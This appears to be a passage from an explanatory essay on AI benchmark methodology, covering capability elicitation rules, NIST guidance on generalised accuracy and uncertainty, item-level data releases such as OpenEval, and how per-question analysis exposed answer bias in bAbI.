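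The code is stricter about failures. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the relevant appendix requires methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model and that match the abilities of people who might misuse it. Developers may need to adjust the prompts, the tools, the amount of computation or even the model's training. This makes sense when the claim is that a model is not dangerous, because a weak attempt to draw out an ability would make even a dangerous model appear safe.

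In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March. Its voluntary practices fall into three groups: defining the objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is written for evaluators' technical staff, but NIST also sought comments from business decision-makers and others who use evaluation reports. In a list of open research questions, NIST notes that claims about capabilities often don't match the construct the benchmark measures.

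A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its generalised accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider set of questions they are meant to represent. Suppose a model always gets the same six of the ten art pairs right and the other four wrong. After a thousand runs we would know its accuracy on those ten pairs almost exactly, but its accuracy on similar pairs could still be anywhere from 31% to 83%. An evaluator who calculated an interval from all ten thousand answers, as if each came from a new pair, would report a margin of about one percentage point.

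To avoid this mistake, NIST recommends statistical models that separate differences between questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. NIST tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks and reports that, in many cases, it also measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) deliberately leaves out how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of its advice on running a test and still draw a conclusion that the results don't support.

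### Publishing every answer

An auditor can't answer many of the eight questions from an average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question, the test conditions, each model's response and how it was scored. Evaluators already produce this information whenever they run a benchmark, but they usually discard it or keep it private. To show that sharing it is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

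An analyst can look for bad questions by correlating models' scores on each question with their scores on the rest of the benchmark. A good question has a clearly positive correlation, because models that are stronger overall get it right more often. One question in MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, had a correlation of 0.84. Others had correlations that were close to zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. The cause might be a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a topic that requires a different ability, so the analyst has to read the question to find out which.

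Individual answers can also show that a benchmark measures something unintended. One part of bAbI, an older benchmark, tests simple deduction with questions like this: wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, so what is Emily afraid of? Researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. If the questions mainly tested deduction, a question's group shouldn't depend on its correct answer. But all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another.

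Models appear to differ in how readily they name particular animals. A model that tends to say "wolf", perhaps because people are often afraid of wolves, will do well on questions whose answer is "wolf" without deducing anything. The average score would not show this. The finding suggests that something other than deduction explains much of the difference between models, though deduction may still play a part.

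One objection is that publishing questions and answers makes contamination worse. The researchers reply that it also helps developers filter out known questions and lets outsiders investigate suspicious scores. They accept compromises such as keeping some questions secret, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication. Their reply is convincing for benchmarks that are already public, where the additional exposure is small. It is weaker for a new private test, which loses much of its value once its questions are out, and for tests of dangerous abilities, where a successful answer may itself be dangerous. Restricted access seems better in those cases. The EU's code similarly requires developers to give regulators detailed evaluation results on request. They need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

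Another objection is the extra work. The responses already exist, but someone has to convert them to a common format, check them and maintain the archive. For a small evaluation, this takes almost no work. The ConnoisseurPairs results consist of 100 choices between A and B, which would fit in a ten-by-ten table. The benchmark's release includes prompts, annotations and code, but its list of contents doesn't mention the models' answers. With that table, a reader could see whether every model failed on the same few imitations, which specialists could then examine, or whether each model failed on different pairs, which would look much more like guessing.
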